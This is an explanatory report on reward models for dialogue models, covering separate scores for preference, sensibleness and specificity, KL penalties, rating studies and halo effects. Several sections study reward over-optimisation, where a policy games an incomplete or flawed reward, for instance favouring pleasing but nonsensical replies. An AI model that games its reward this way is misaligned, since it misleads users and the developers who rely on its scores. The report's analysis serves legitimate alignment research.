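# Separate reward scores for preference, quality and coherence in training dialogue models

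## Preference training and the qualities of a good reply

A dialogue model is a language model trained to write the next reply in a conversation. Developers commonly use preference training, in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they will choose, and the dialogue model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. The second model gives each reply a single score, but a good reply has several qualities, such as pleasing the person who receives it and making sense. Some developers therefore train separate scores for different qualities and combine them.

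A user can enjoy a reply that makes no sense. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot that Google trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, and included some of its failures alongside its successes. In one failure, a user who feels low asks for a lame joke. Meena tells one about a scarecrow that wins an award for being "outstanding in his field", then repeats the punchline in nearly every reply, even after the user asks for no more jokes. When the user remarks that Meena seems really into the discussion, it agrees and adds, "Because he was outstanding in his field!" The user is amused by this nonsensical explanation and replies, "haha, borderline creepy but still funny".

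A product that measures success by laughter, heart reactions or further messages would count that reply as a success. A rater judging whether it made sense would presumably fail it. The example is limited, since Adiwardana and colleagues picked it for being particularly bad, and the user is laughing at the bot at least as much as with it, writing "i think i broke you" one turn later. Preference training did not cause the failure, since Meena had none. But suppose a developer gave this log to a reward model as an example of a well-received reply. Can one score, learned from what people like, keep both virtues in the replies of a model trained on it? If not, do separate scores do better?

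### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to raise the reward model's score. Large developers now add other steps before and after these, notably reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert describes preference training as handling what is hard to check, mostly style and subtle human preferences. Ordinary conversation is largely of this kind, because a remark like "I love tennis" has no single correct reply.

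Preference training starts with people comparing model outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI study, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) paid labellers to read a passage from a book and pick the best of four short continuations, judging, for instance, which was the most positive in tone. They used choices because people in their early trials struggled to give consistent numerical marks. People's choices were also inconsistent. On four-way comparisons for sentiment and for summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and on sentiment they agreed with the hired labellers only 38% of the time. Even so, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

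Next comes the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top, which turns a reply and its context into one number, r. To get from choices to numbers, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each item a hidden strength and treats each comparison as a noisy contest between two strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

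If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. In training, the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, which here is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the average loss over all comparisons as low as it can.

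*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this formula a modelling assumption. The assumption is a substantial one for dialogue because it gives each reply only one number. A person may have chosen A because it was warm, or because B contradicted itself, but the model is fitted to the same win either way. Whatever trade-off people make between warmth and coherence when they choose becomes part of r. Nobody set that trade-off, and the developer cannot work it out from the score.

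In the last step the language model becomes what the field calls the policy: a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. It writes replies to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The difficulty is that the reward model learned from the replies of the starting model. The further the policy moves away from those, the less reason there is to trust the scores. So developers subtract a charge for moving, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy then trains on

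R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

where π is the probability that the policy now gives the reply, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets how heavy the charge is. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become twenty times more probable than it used to be pays 0.1 × log 20, about 0.30, so a raw score of 2 counts as 1.70. The average of log(π / ρ) over the policy's own replies is the KL divergence itself, a measure of how far the policy has travelled. The formula is still standard: *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the same penalty in its summary of the canonical method.

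Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty for several reasons, one of which was to maintain "coherence and topicality" while their labellers judged style. The preference score did not have to cover coherence, because the starting model already wrote coherent text and the penalty kept the policy close to it. In a test that used a classifier of positive product reviews as the reward, they noted that training without the penalty would lead to incoherent continuations. Loosening the constraint let the policy earn more reward but made its text less natural.

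The penalty helps keep replies coherent, takes little compute and needs no labels. But it measures only distance from the starting model, so an apt reply that was improbable under that model receives the same penalty as equally improbable gibberish. And if the starting model tends to give vague replies, staying close to it preserves the vagueness as well as the coherence.

### Sensibleness and specificity

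Scoring coherence directly requires a definition that raters can apply. For Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues defined it with two yes-or-no questions about each reply, asked in a fixed order.

The rater first judges the reply's *sensibleness*, which is whether it makes sense in its conversation. The rater is told to use common sense and to answer no if anything seems off, whether confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. Contradictions count against sensibleness. For example, it would not be sensible for a speaker to say they dislike films just after naming science fiction as a favourite kind of film.

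If the reply passes, the rater judges its *specificity*, which is whether it is specific to this conversation. For example, if someone writes "I love tennis," the reply "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific because it is about tennis. The reply "That's nice" makes sense but is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations.

Raters are asked the second question, whether a reply is specific, because a vague reply can easily pass the first, whether it makes sense. Adiwardana and colleagues showed this with GenericBot, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70% of GenericBot's replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. They rated none of GenericBot's replies as specific, compared with 39% of DialoGPT's. Whether raters found "I don't know" sensible also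 depended on the context. They accepted it as an answer to a question about one's favourite island, but not when the speaker had just named Fiji and was asked what was nice about it.

Replies can also be specific without making sense. In another version of the island conversation, one speaker has named Fiji, and DialoGPT replies "Fiji is awesome!" but then objects that "Fiji and Oceania are more popular at the moment". The reply is on topic, but it compares Fiji with itself, and raters marked it as not sensible. It was also marked as not specific, but only because the protocol treats every reply that isn't sensible as not specific. A "specific" label in the Meena data therefore always means "sensible and specific". A specificity score trained on these labels partly measures sensibleness, so the two scores are less separate than their names suggest.

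Adiwardana and colleagues averaged the percentage of replies labelled sensible and the percentage labelled specific into one figure, the Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA). Volunteers and paid workers held free conversations with several chatbots, and raters labelled the replies. GenericBot answered a fixed set of prompts instead.

| Speaker | Sensible (%) | Specific (%) | SSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
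| People | 97 | 75 | 86 |
| Mitsuku | 72 | 40 | 56 |
| Cleverbot | 68 | 45 | 56 |
| DialoGPT | 57 | 39 | 48 |
| GenericBot | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| XiaoIce | 45 | 17 | 31 |

Meena scored 79% on the sensibleness and specificity average (SSA). People fall short of 100% mainly because about a quarter of what they say to one another is not specific, which suggests that a perfect score would be an odd target for a chatbot. Mitsuku and Cleverbot have the same average, 56%, but Mitsuku makes more sense and Cleverbot is more specific. Adiwardana and colleagues describe Cleverbot's replies as more often borderline nonsensical. Training a model on SSA alone would not favor either chatbot's replies over the other's.

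XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot designed for long-term engagement, has the lowest SSA in the table. Volunteers who talked to it reported empathy and personality, but also replies that were often generic and did not always make sense. This looks like the scarecrow conversation on a larger scale. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the testers shared accounts and could not reset XiaoIce's memory between conversations, both of which its makers said would hurt its performance. The public version at the time may also have been a reduced one.

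Two raters gave the same answer about 76% of the time on sensibleness and about 66% on specificity. Corrected for chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 and 0.30. This is modest, which is why the study pooled five raters per reply. However, when separate raters judged whether replies looked human, their verdicts followed SSA closely across the chatbots tested. SSA therefore seems to be a fair way to rank whole systems, but one rater's answer is a weak signal about a single reply, which is what a reward model has to score.

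Two years later, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a much larger Google dialogue model whose replies could be sensible and specific but still useless, such as advice to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it. The paper added a third quality, *interestingness*, for replies that were insightful, unexpected or witty, or that would catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity. A reply earned each label if at least three of five raters said yes, and only specific replies could count as interesting. Raters who were unsure had to choose the harsher answer. The model then learned to predict these labels and used the predictions to choose among its own candidate replies.

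### What a single label can mix together

*Coherence* here means how well the parts of a reply fit with each other and with the conversation. Sensibleness is the simplest test of coherence, but it is slightly broader because replies with factual errors also fail it. A reply that dates a battle to the wrong century can be coherent but still fail the test. Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledged that sensibleness combines several qualities, and suggested that later work might split it into consistency, common sense, relevance and factual correctness.

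A single "good" label can combine three separate facts about a reply: whether it was coherent, whether the user liked it, and whether a trained rater judged it good against written criteria. A live product observes whether the user liked it through signals such as a thumbs-up, a heart or the decision to keep chatting. The user was in the conversation and wanted something from it, whereas LaMDA's raters read hypothetical exchanges between "A" and "B" and were told to assume that the text shown was all that A and B had ever said to each other. The raters could catch a contradiction that an amused user let pass, but had no way to know that the user had enjoyed a private joke.

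Labels for preference, quality and coherence can disagree in most combinations. An incoherent reply can amuse its user, and "I don't know" can be coherent but please nobody. An accurate reply may meet every written criterion and still get a thumbs-down from a user who hoped for a different answer. If a developer pools thumbs ratings, rater choices and coherence checks into one set of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model will still fit a single score to each reply, and the disagreements will look like noise.

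Researchers use *quality* for several of these things, which makes the literature harder to follow. Lambert notes that a reward model's output is often taken as the probability that a text is "of high quality", and explains that this means the answer people chose, so quality in this sense is the same as preference. Thoppilan and colleagues define quality as the average of sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. They do not ask whether the user liked the reply, and they say they wanted to keep interestingness distinct from a reply's power to draw the user into further conversation. In this report, *quality* means the merit of a reply judged against stated criteria, whether or not the user liked it. If those criteria include coherence, the quality and coherence scores overlap, and a developer who adds them together counts coherence twice.

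How much this matters depends on how strongly the developer optimises the score. *Over-optimisation* is training past the point where a rising reward score still means better replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set out to measure this effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a regime in which raising the proxy reward (the score in use) always lowers the true reward (what the score was meant to measure). It treats this as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

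## Theory: what maximising one incomplete score does

When training under a KL penalty succeeds completely, so that no other policy would earn a higher average of R = r − β × log(π / ρ), there is an exact formula for the result. Each reply ends up with the probability

π = ρ × exp(r / β) / Z

where ρ is again the reply's probability under the starting model and Z is whatever number makes all the probabilities add up to one.

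At the best policy, R must be equal for every reply. Otherwise, the policy could raise its average R by moving a little probability from a reply with a lower R to one with a higher R. Setting R to a constant and solving for π gives the exponential formula.

Physicists have long used this distribution under the names of Boltzmann and Gibbs. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists derived it again in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as a way of updating beliefs, in which the starting model is the prior and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence. The same formula holds whether the reward comes from a learned preference score or a program that checks answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized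 RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

### A worked example with three replies

Suppose a dialogue model can give only three replies to some message. Reply A is sensible and specific, B is sensible but generic, and C is gushing and makes no sense. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. People tend to like gushing replies, so the preference rewards are 1 for A, 1.5 for B and 2 for C. These probabilities and rewards are invented for illustration.

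| Reward | β | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | Average preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 60 | 30 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Preference | 1 | 44 | 36 | 20 | 1.38 |
| Preference | 0.25 | 7 | 27 | 66 | 1.79 |
| Preference + sensibleness | 0.25 | 21 | 76 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Preference + sensibleness + specificity | 0.25 | 93 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.03 |

With β at 1, training on preference alone doubles C's share to about 20%. With β at 0.25, C's share rises to about 66%, and only a third of the policy's replies make sense, down from nine in ten before training. The preference score rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that score would see steady progress.

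The jump is so large because the odds depend exponentially on the reward. Training multiplies the odds of C against A by exp((2 − 1) / β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 55 when β is 0.25. Cutting the penalty to a quarter therefore makes this factor about 20 times larger.

With β still at 0.25, adding one point to every sensible reply cuts C's share to about 3%. Most of what C loses goes to B, the generic reply, which people like better than A, and B rises to about 76%. Adding another point for specificity, which only A earns, brings A to about 93%. Correcting the first omission therefore mainly helped B, the reply that gained most from the missing specificity score. Together, the two additions also reduce the average preference reward to 1.03, which is a loss for users if that reward measured something they really value.

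Real training only approximates this. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that nobody can list every possible reply to a message, so the policy learns from samples. It also notes that as β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward replies among those the starting model could produce at all. In the example, with preference as the only reward, the policy already gives C a 98% probability at a β of 0.1.

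A low β also narrows the range of replies, and adding more scores does not prevent this. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a policy that cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly, which is true of any real network. When β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs any loss of closeness to the starting model, and training drifts towards a narrow set of replies. The distribution in the last row of the table is already narrow. A is the best reply, but a chatbot that gives it 93% of the time will be repetitive.

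### When an incomplete score must do harm

The example was designed to fail, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general argument. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Its theorem has four premises.

1. The person values every attribute. More of any one is better if the others stay the same.
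2. The attributes compete for a limited resource. Raising any of them uses some of it up, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.
3. The machine's objective, the proxy, leaves out at least one attribute. It rises with each attribute that it does include.
4. The machine keeps improving the proxy until it gets as high as it can go. The proxy never changes.

If the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the process had settled with an omitted attribute still above its minimum. The machine could lower that attribute slightly, use the resource this frees to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This requires no hostility to the omitted attribute, because lowering it frees resources without reducing the score.

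Driving an attribute to its minimum may still be worthwhile if the gains elsewhere are large enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore prove a second result, about when the person is sure to lose. Roughly, it requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, total value drops below any given level. They illustrate this with a recommendation system that has four goals: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimises only the first two, total value rises, levels off and then falls. Optimising any other pair also ends in a loss.

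*Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical study of the same model, shows that the result is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem guarantees harm only if the neglected feature can fall far enough. Suppose total value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and a machine maximises happiness alone. It finishes with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, the lowest it can go. This is a loss for someone who began with 3 of each, a total of 6, but a small gain for someone who began with 2 of each. Neth also objects that the condition for unlimited loss excludes any scale of value that has a lower limit.

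Neth's replacement condition is easier to check. It requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Sensibleness in a chatbot plausibly meets this condition, because most of a decent starting model's replies make sense, and no amount of charm would make up for a model whose replies never did. But this too is a claim only about where optimisation ends, not about how soon the damage begins.

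NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* in 2020, but the meta-review questioned how far its results apply to real systems. Two of the theorem's premises look doubtful for dialogue models.

The premise of a shared resource is the more doubtful one. Warmth and sense share no limited resource, except perhaps the length of the reply, and plenty of replies have both. The probabilities of all replies must add up to one, however, so raising one lowers the total left for the others. In the example, C gained probability at A's expense because no available reply was both gushing and sensible. Had there been a fourth reply that made sense, pleased people as much as C and started with the same probability, its probability would have risen with C's. An incomplete score is dangerous to the extent that the replies it favours are bad in the respect it ignores. Whether they are depends on the data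 and cannot be derived from the theorem.

The other weak premise is that optimisation is unlimited. Developers limit it with a KL penalty or by ending the training run, and at a β of 1 the damage in the example was modest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies that work in a similar way. The first is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute at its present value, so that gains in the proxy are real gains. A KL penalty is a crude version of this, since it discourages every change alike. The second is to change the proxy as conditions change, which in dialogue training means collecting new human judgements on the current policy's replies and retraining the reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, though each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

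In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the theory to agents that know their environment well enough to find the outcome a fixed objective ranks highest. They conclude that, under their conditions, a safe objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about the designer's wishes. This also applies to objectives that combine several kinds of reward. However, the result concerns extremely competent agents. In the same model, an agent with suitably limited abilities produces valuable outcomes, and a KL penalty is meant to maintain that situation.

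### Over-optimisation curves

These arguments imply that the true value of a policy's replies can rise and then fall as training continues. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of judgements, because they would have to rate replies at every stage. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They called its score the gold reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each small model and measured how the gold reward changed.

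They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n replies and keeps the one that scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a describes how fast replies improve at first, and b describes how quickly that improvement turns into decline. Under best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a / b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

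Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not over-optimise any sooner. The KL penalty stopped the policy's movement earlier, much as ending the run would have, and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. The researchers warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

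The small reward models in these runs learned from the gold model's own labels, and the gold model's score was also the test, so no attribute was missing from the target. The curves therefore show what happens when a model estimates the right target badly, although a very small model may in effect leave out whatever it cannot represent. Papers, including Neth's, often cite these curves alongside the incomplete-proxy theorem, but the curves are evidence of a different fault.

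Random error alone does not explain the decline either. If a proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, then on average half of any rise in the proxy comes from the gold reward and half from noise. Gao and colleagues worked this out for normally distributed rewards and noise, and noted that the gold reward would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Since the gold reward fell, the errors must have been more harmful than this kind of noise, perhaps because they were concentrated in the unusual replies that optimisation selects.

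*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. One of its experiments is relevant to separate scores. Reward-trained models often learn to write at length, so the researchers added a length correction to the objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality but left the policy free to exploit other flaws. It did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

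The result also depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when large errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), loosening the KL penalty allows the best policy to become arbitrarily good. When extreme errors are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a policy can get an enormous reward with little KL divergence from the starting model while being no better than that model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but others may not be.

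Theory now also allows curves other than rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which optimising an imperfect proxy may bring steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, or decline followed by recovery. The simplest harmless case is a score that is wrong by the same amount for every reply, because it still ranks replies perfectly and the error cancels out in the exponential formula. The size of a reward model's errors thus matters less than whether they favour the replies that optimisation makes more common.

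The most substantial revision concerns how the amount of preference data affects the curve, for which Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the data therefore justifies only a small, fixed increase in K.

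They tested the data half of the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noiseless labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. It still explained about 95% when noise had reversed a third of the labels. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the square root is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. If the rule holds exactly, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises peak gold reward by about 40%. The gold standard was again a single score from a single model, so this part of the rule also concerns estimation and doesn't cover omitted attributes.

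He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, qualify the usual advice to stay near the starting model. They argue that a fixed starting point keeps the policy from good replies that the starting model rarely gives, so they split the penalty between distance from the starting model and distance from the current policy. On a helpfulness task, a language model acting as judge preferred the resulting replies to the starting model's 88% of the time, compared with 81% for the standard method. Such a judge also misses some flaws, but the result suggests that a strict KL penalty can reduce quality as well as protect it.

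### Is a single number the problem?

One objection to separate scores is that the developer usually adds them up again. In the last row of the table, the policy trained on totals of 3 for A, 2.5 for B and 2 for C. Training would have gone the same way if someone had written those totals down directly as a single reward, which suggests that the fault doesn't lie in using one number.

Reinforcement learning researchers have also debated whether a single reward is enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that maximising one reward in a rich environment is enough to produce perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence. They argued that one reward can cover several goals because it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They thought methods designed for several objectives solved a special case and would not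 usually carry over to the general problem.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that this gets the relation backwards, since a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. They granted that a weighted sum turns many objectives into one number, but argued that some good compromises are not the best choice under any set of fixed weights. They also argued that some priorities have no numerical form, such as a strict ordering in which no gain on a lesser goal can make up for a loss on a greater one. They added that an agent that has learned about each objective separately can adapt quickly when priorities change. If it behaves badly, its designers can also find out which trade-off was responsible, whereas with a single reward they can see only that the action scored highest.

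The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask whether maximising a single reward can give rise to intelligence, and they expect the answer to depend little on which reward is used. Even a reward for collecting pebbles might work. A chatbot developer already has a capable language model and cares a great deal about which reward it is trained on, so the hypothesis offers the developer little reassurance even if it is correct.

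The objection succeeds on the narrower question. A policy trained on a weighted sum receives only one number, and the three-reply example went wrong because that number lacked information about sense and specificity. Vamplew and colleagues' mathematical points apply to weighted sums and are a reason to consider gates and constraints instead, but they are weaker when an attribute is either present or absent. If preference rewards lie between 1 and 2, a sensibleness bonus of more than one point is enough to rank every sensible reply above every senseless one.

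The practical arguments for separate scores hold up better. Separate scores let a developer collect labels for each attribute from people asked about that attribute, set the trade-off as an explicit weight that can be changed without new labels, and see which attribute fell during a training run. These benefits all arise before or after the scores are added together, and none of them requires training the policy on more than one number.

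### Which faults separate scores can repair

A reward can leave out an attribute, give it the wrong weight, or estimate it badly. Neth similarly distinguishes proxies that ignore some features from proxies that include the right features but combine them wrongly. Any of these faults can give a poor reply a high score, but they need different remedies.

Separate scores repair omission better than any other fault in a reward. In the example, adding a specificity score helps in a way that reweighting the existing scores cannot. If the reward covers only preference and sensibleness, A never gets beyond about 21%, however large the sensibleness bonus, because nothing in the reward penalises B for being generic. However, somebody must first think of the missing attribute and find a way to measure it. Neth points out that, for any set of proxies, doing well on all of them does not protect a feature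 that none of them measures.

Separate scores let a developer adjust a wrong weight, but they don't determine the right one. Adding a sensibleness score but multiplying it by 0.1 changes little, and C still makes up about 57% of the replies at a β of 0.25. Small mistakes of this kind can have large effects, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows for a related error. In its main example, an agent receives a slight reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. The best policy for that reward is to stay in that state indefinitely. A developer who rewards further messages because satisfied users tend to send them may be making the same mistake. Still, a weight that somebody chose is easier to find and correct than one implicit in a preference model.

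Bad estimation is the hardest fault to fix with separate scores, because each new score comes from another model that makes errors. If the sensibleness model wrongly passes C, all three replies gain the same point, which cancels out, and C returns to 66%, as if the score did not exist. Optimisation makes such errors more likely to matter, because the policy earns reward for any reply the model scores as sensible, whether or not it is.

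However, a narrow question may be easier to learn than a general preference, and a senseless reply must now score highly with the sensibleness model as well as the preference model. Dividing the labels among several scores may also do less harm than expected. If the √log M rule carried over to each score, splitting 300,000 comparisons equally among three would lower the ceiling for each by only about 4%. But the rule comes from comparisons labelled by one consistent model, and human raters agree only modestly about whether a single reply is sensible or specific. Reward models built on the same language model may also make the same errors, in which case one strange reply could score highly with all of them.

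## Rating studies: what people's preferences contain

Separate reward scores need separate labels, and most of those labels begin as people's judgements. If raters call every reply they like accurate, clear and relevant, even when it isn't, reward models trained on those ratings will all learn much the same thing. So it matters how well raters can tell these attributes apart.

### One factor in the Beam ratings

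The strongest evidence against separate scores comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), which the AI company Reflection published with its first open-weight language model. During training, annotators compared Beam's replies with those of other models. They scored replies on a five-point scale for nine attributes (safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding the user's intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone) and also gave an overall preference. Five people judged each pair, and the company used the average of the three who agreed most as the true label.

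Reflection then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few hidden quantities that would explain why many ratings rise and fall together. One factor dominated, and it correlated at 0.95 with overall preference, so the two share about 90% of their variation (0.95 squared). The company noted that this fits the Bradley–Terry assumption that each reply has a single strength. This evidence suggests that a developer who trained nine reward models on the nine sets of ratings would gain little over training one.

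Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, had already found something similar. In a pilot study reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 514 Americans to do six everyday tasks with six models and rate each experience on 30 scales. They expected five underlying attributes. But the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, above the maximum possible value of 1, and they called such attributes "empirically indistinguishable". Trust and safety overlapped somewhat less with the rest.

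Averaging ratings can make attributes look more closely related than they are in individual conversations. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports ratings of voice assistants over 776 interactions. At the level of single interactions, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.63 with naturalness and 0.78 with effectiveness. When the researchers averaged the ratings by model, the correlations rose to about 0.95 or higher, presumably because a stronger model tends to be better at everything. Reflection averaged over raters rather than over whole models, but that also removes disagreement between raters.

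Studies that ask about different things also find weaker correlations. In *QoNext* (2025), users' overall ratings correlated at 0.93 with the quality of a reply's content, but at only 0.47 with the experience of receiving it, which includes delays and interruptions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) is the most relevant to dialogue. Across 874 individual ratings, overall quality correlated at 0.66 with interestingness, 0.57 with how well a reply maintained context and 0.50 with naturalness. Maintaining context, which is close to coherence, shared only about a third of its variation with overall quality.

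### Why the weights moved

The Beam report also has a result that seems to contradict the single factor. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new labels on the latest model versions' replies to 200 to 300 prompts. In early batches, people's preferences depended most on coverage (whether a reply dealt with every relevant part of the request in enough depth). As the model improved, coverage mattered less and focus (the absence of tangents, filler and repetition) mattered more.

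Both results can be true, because a single factor can summarise the ratings well within each batch even if the weights behind it change between batches. Suppose reply X scores 5 for coverage and 3 for focus, while reply Y scores 4 and 5. If coverage has a weight of 0.7 and focus 0.3, X wins by 4.4 to 4.3. With the weights reversed, Y wins by 4.7 to 3.6. A reward model fitted to the early batch would still favour X after people had begun to prefer Y.

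The weights could also have shifted without any change in people's taste. An attribute can predict people's choices only if the replies differ in it. Once nearly every reply covers the whole request, coverage no longer predicts most choices, even if people would still mark down an incomplete reply as heavily as before. In that case, a fixed formula might have kept working. The shift in weights alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Still, a developer with only overall preferences would not have seen the shift. This is a reason to measure the attributes separately, but it is not enough to justify rewarding them separately.

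*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction in general terms, separating the preferences a dataset can measure, which are limited to the ways its replies differ, from the preferences its annotators express. People received the same instruction for two datasets, to start conversations about their values. In one dataset, the replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In the other, a single model wrote four replies with deliberately diverse values, and these differed in content.

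The effect of coherence is especially likely to disappear from ratings in this way. Current models seldom write nonsense, so raters can rarely show how much they mind it. A near-zero weight on coherence in such data would mean that nearly all the replies were coherent. A developer who took it to mean that users don't care about coherence could drop a score that later training would need.

### The halo effect

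The Beam annotators gave both the attribute ratings and the overall preference, so their ratings may show a halo effect, in which a general impression influences the rating of each attribute. An annotator who has decided that a reply is good may rate it highly for clarity, correctness and tone without checking any of them.

A halo can make ratings of unrelated attributes correlate strongly. Suppose two attributes are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a rater adds half of their sum to each mark as a general impression. The two sets of marks will then correlate at 0.6, and factor analysis would find a common factor that comes from the rater rather than the replies. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of marking for second-language writing, notes that high correlations among attribute scores may reflect real connections as well as a halo.

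In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed annotators some replies paired with prompts they did not answer. Annotators rightly marked these replies down for relevance. They also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions, although pairing a reply with the wrong prompt does not change its accuracy or internal consistency. Self-contradiction is a failure of coherence, so coherence labels can reflect a rater's dislike of some other flaw.

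Language models used as judges also show a halo effect, in which a general impression of a text influences the scores for its separate attributes. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, grouped texts by whether people had given their attributes similar or divergent scores. A judge that relies on a general impression should do worse on the divergent texts. When general-purpose judges rated whether news summaries were consistent with their sources, their correlation with human scores differed between the two groups by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model. For a method that breaks a summary into separate facts and checks each one, the gap was about 0.05 and not statistically significant. Asking narrow, checkable questions seems to limit the halo effect better than asking for a rating of a named attribute.

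Low correlations between ratings of different attributes don't prove that the rater distinguished them well either. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), human ratings of feedback to students were positively correlated across several attributes, while a model's ratings were almost uncorrelated. The model may have distinguished the attributes, but random ratings would also be uncorrelated. The difference could also come from the feedback itself, since the people and the model rated different sets.

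### What the PRISM ratings add

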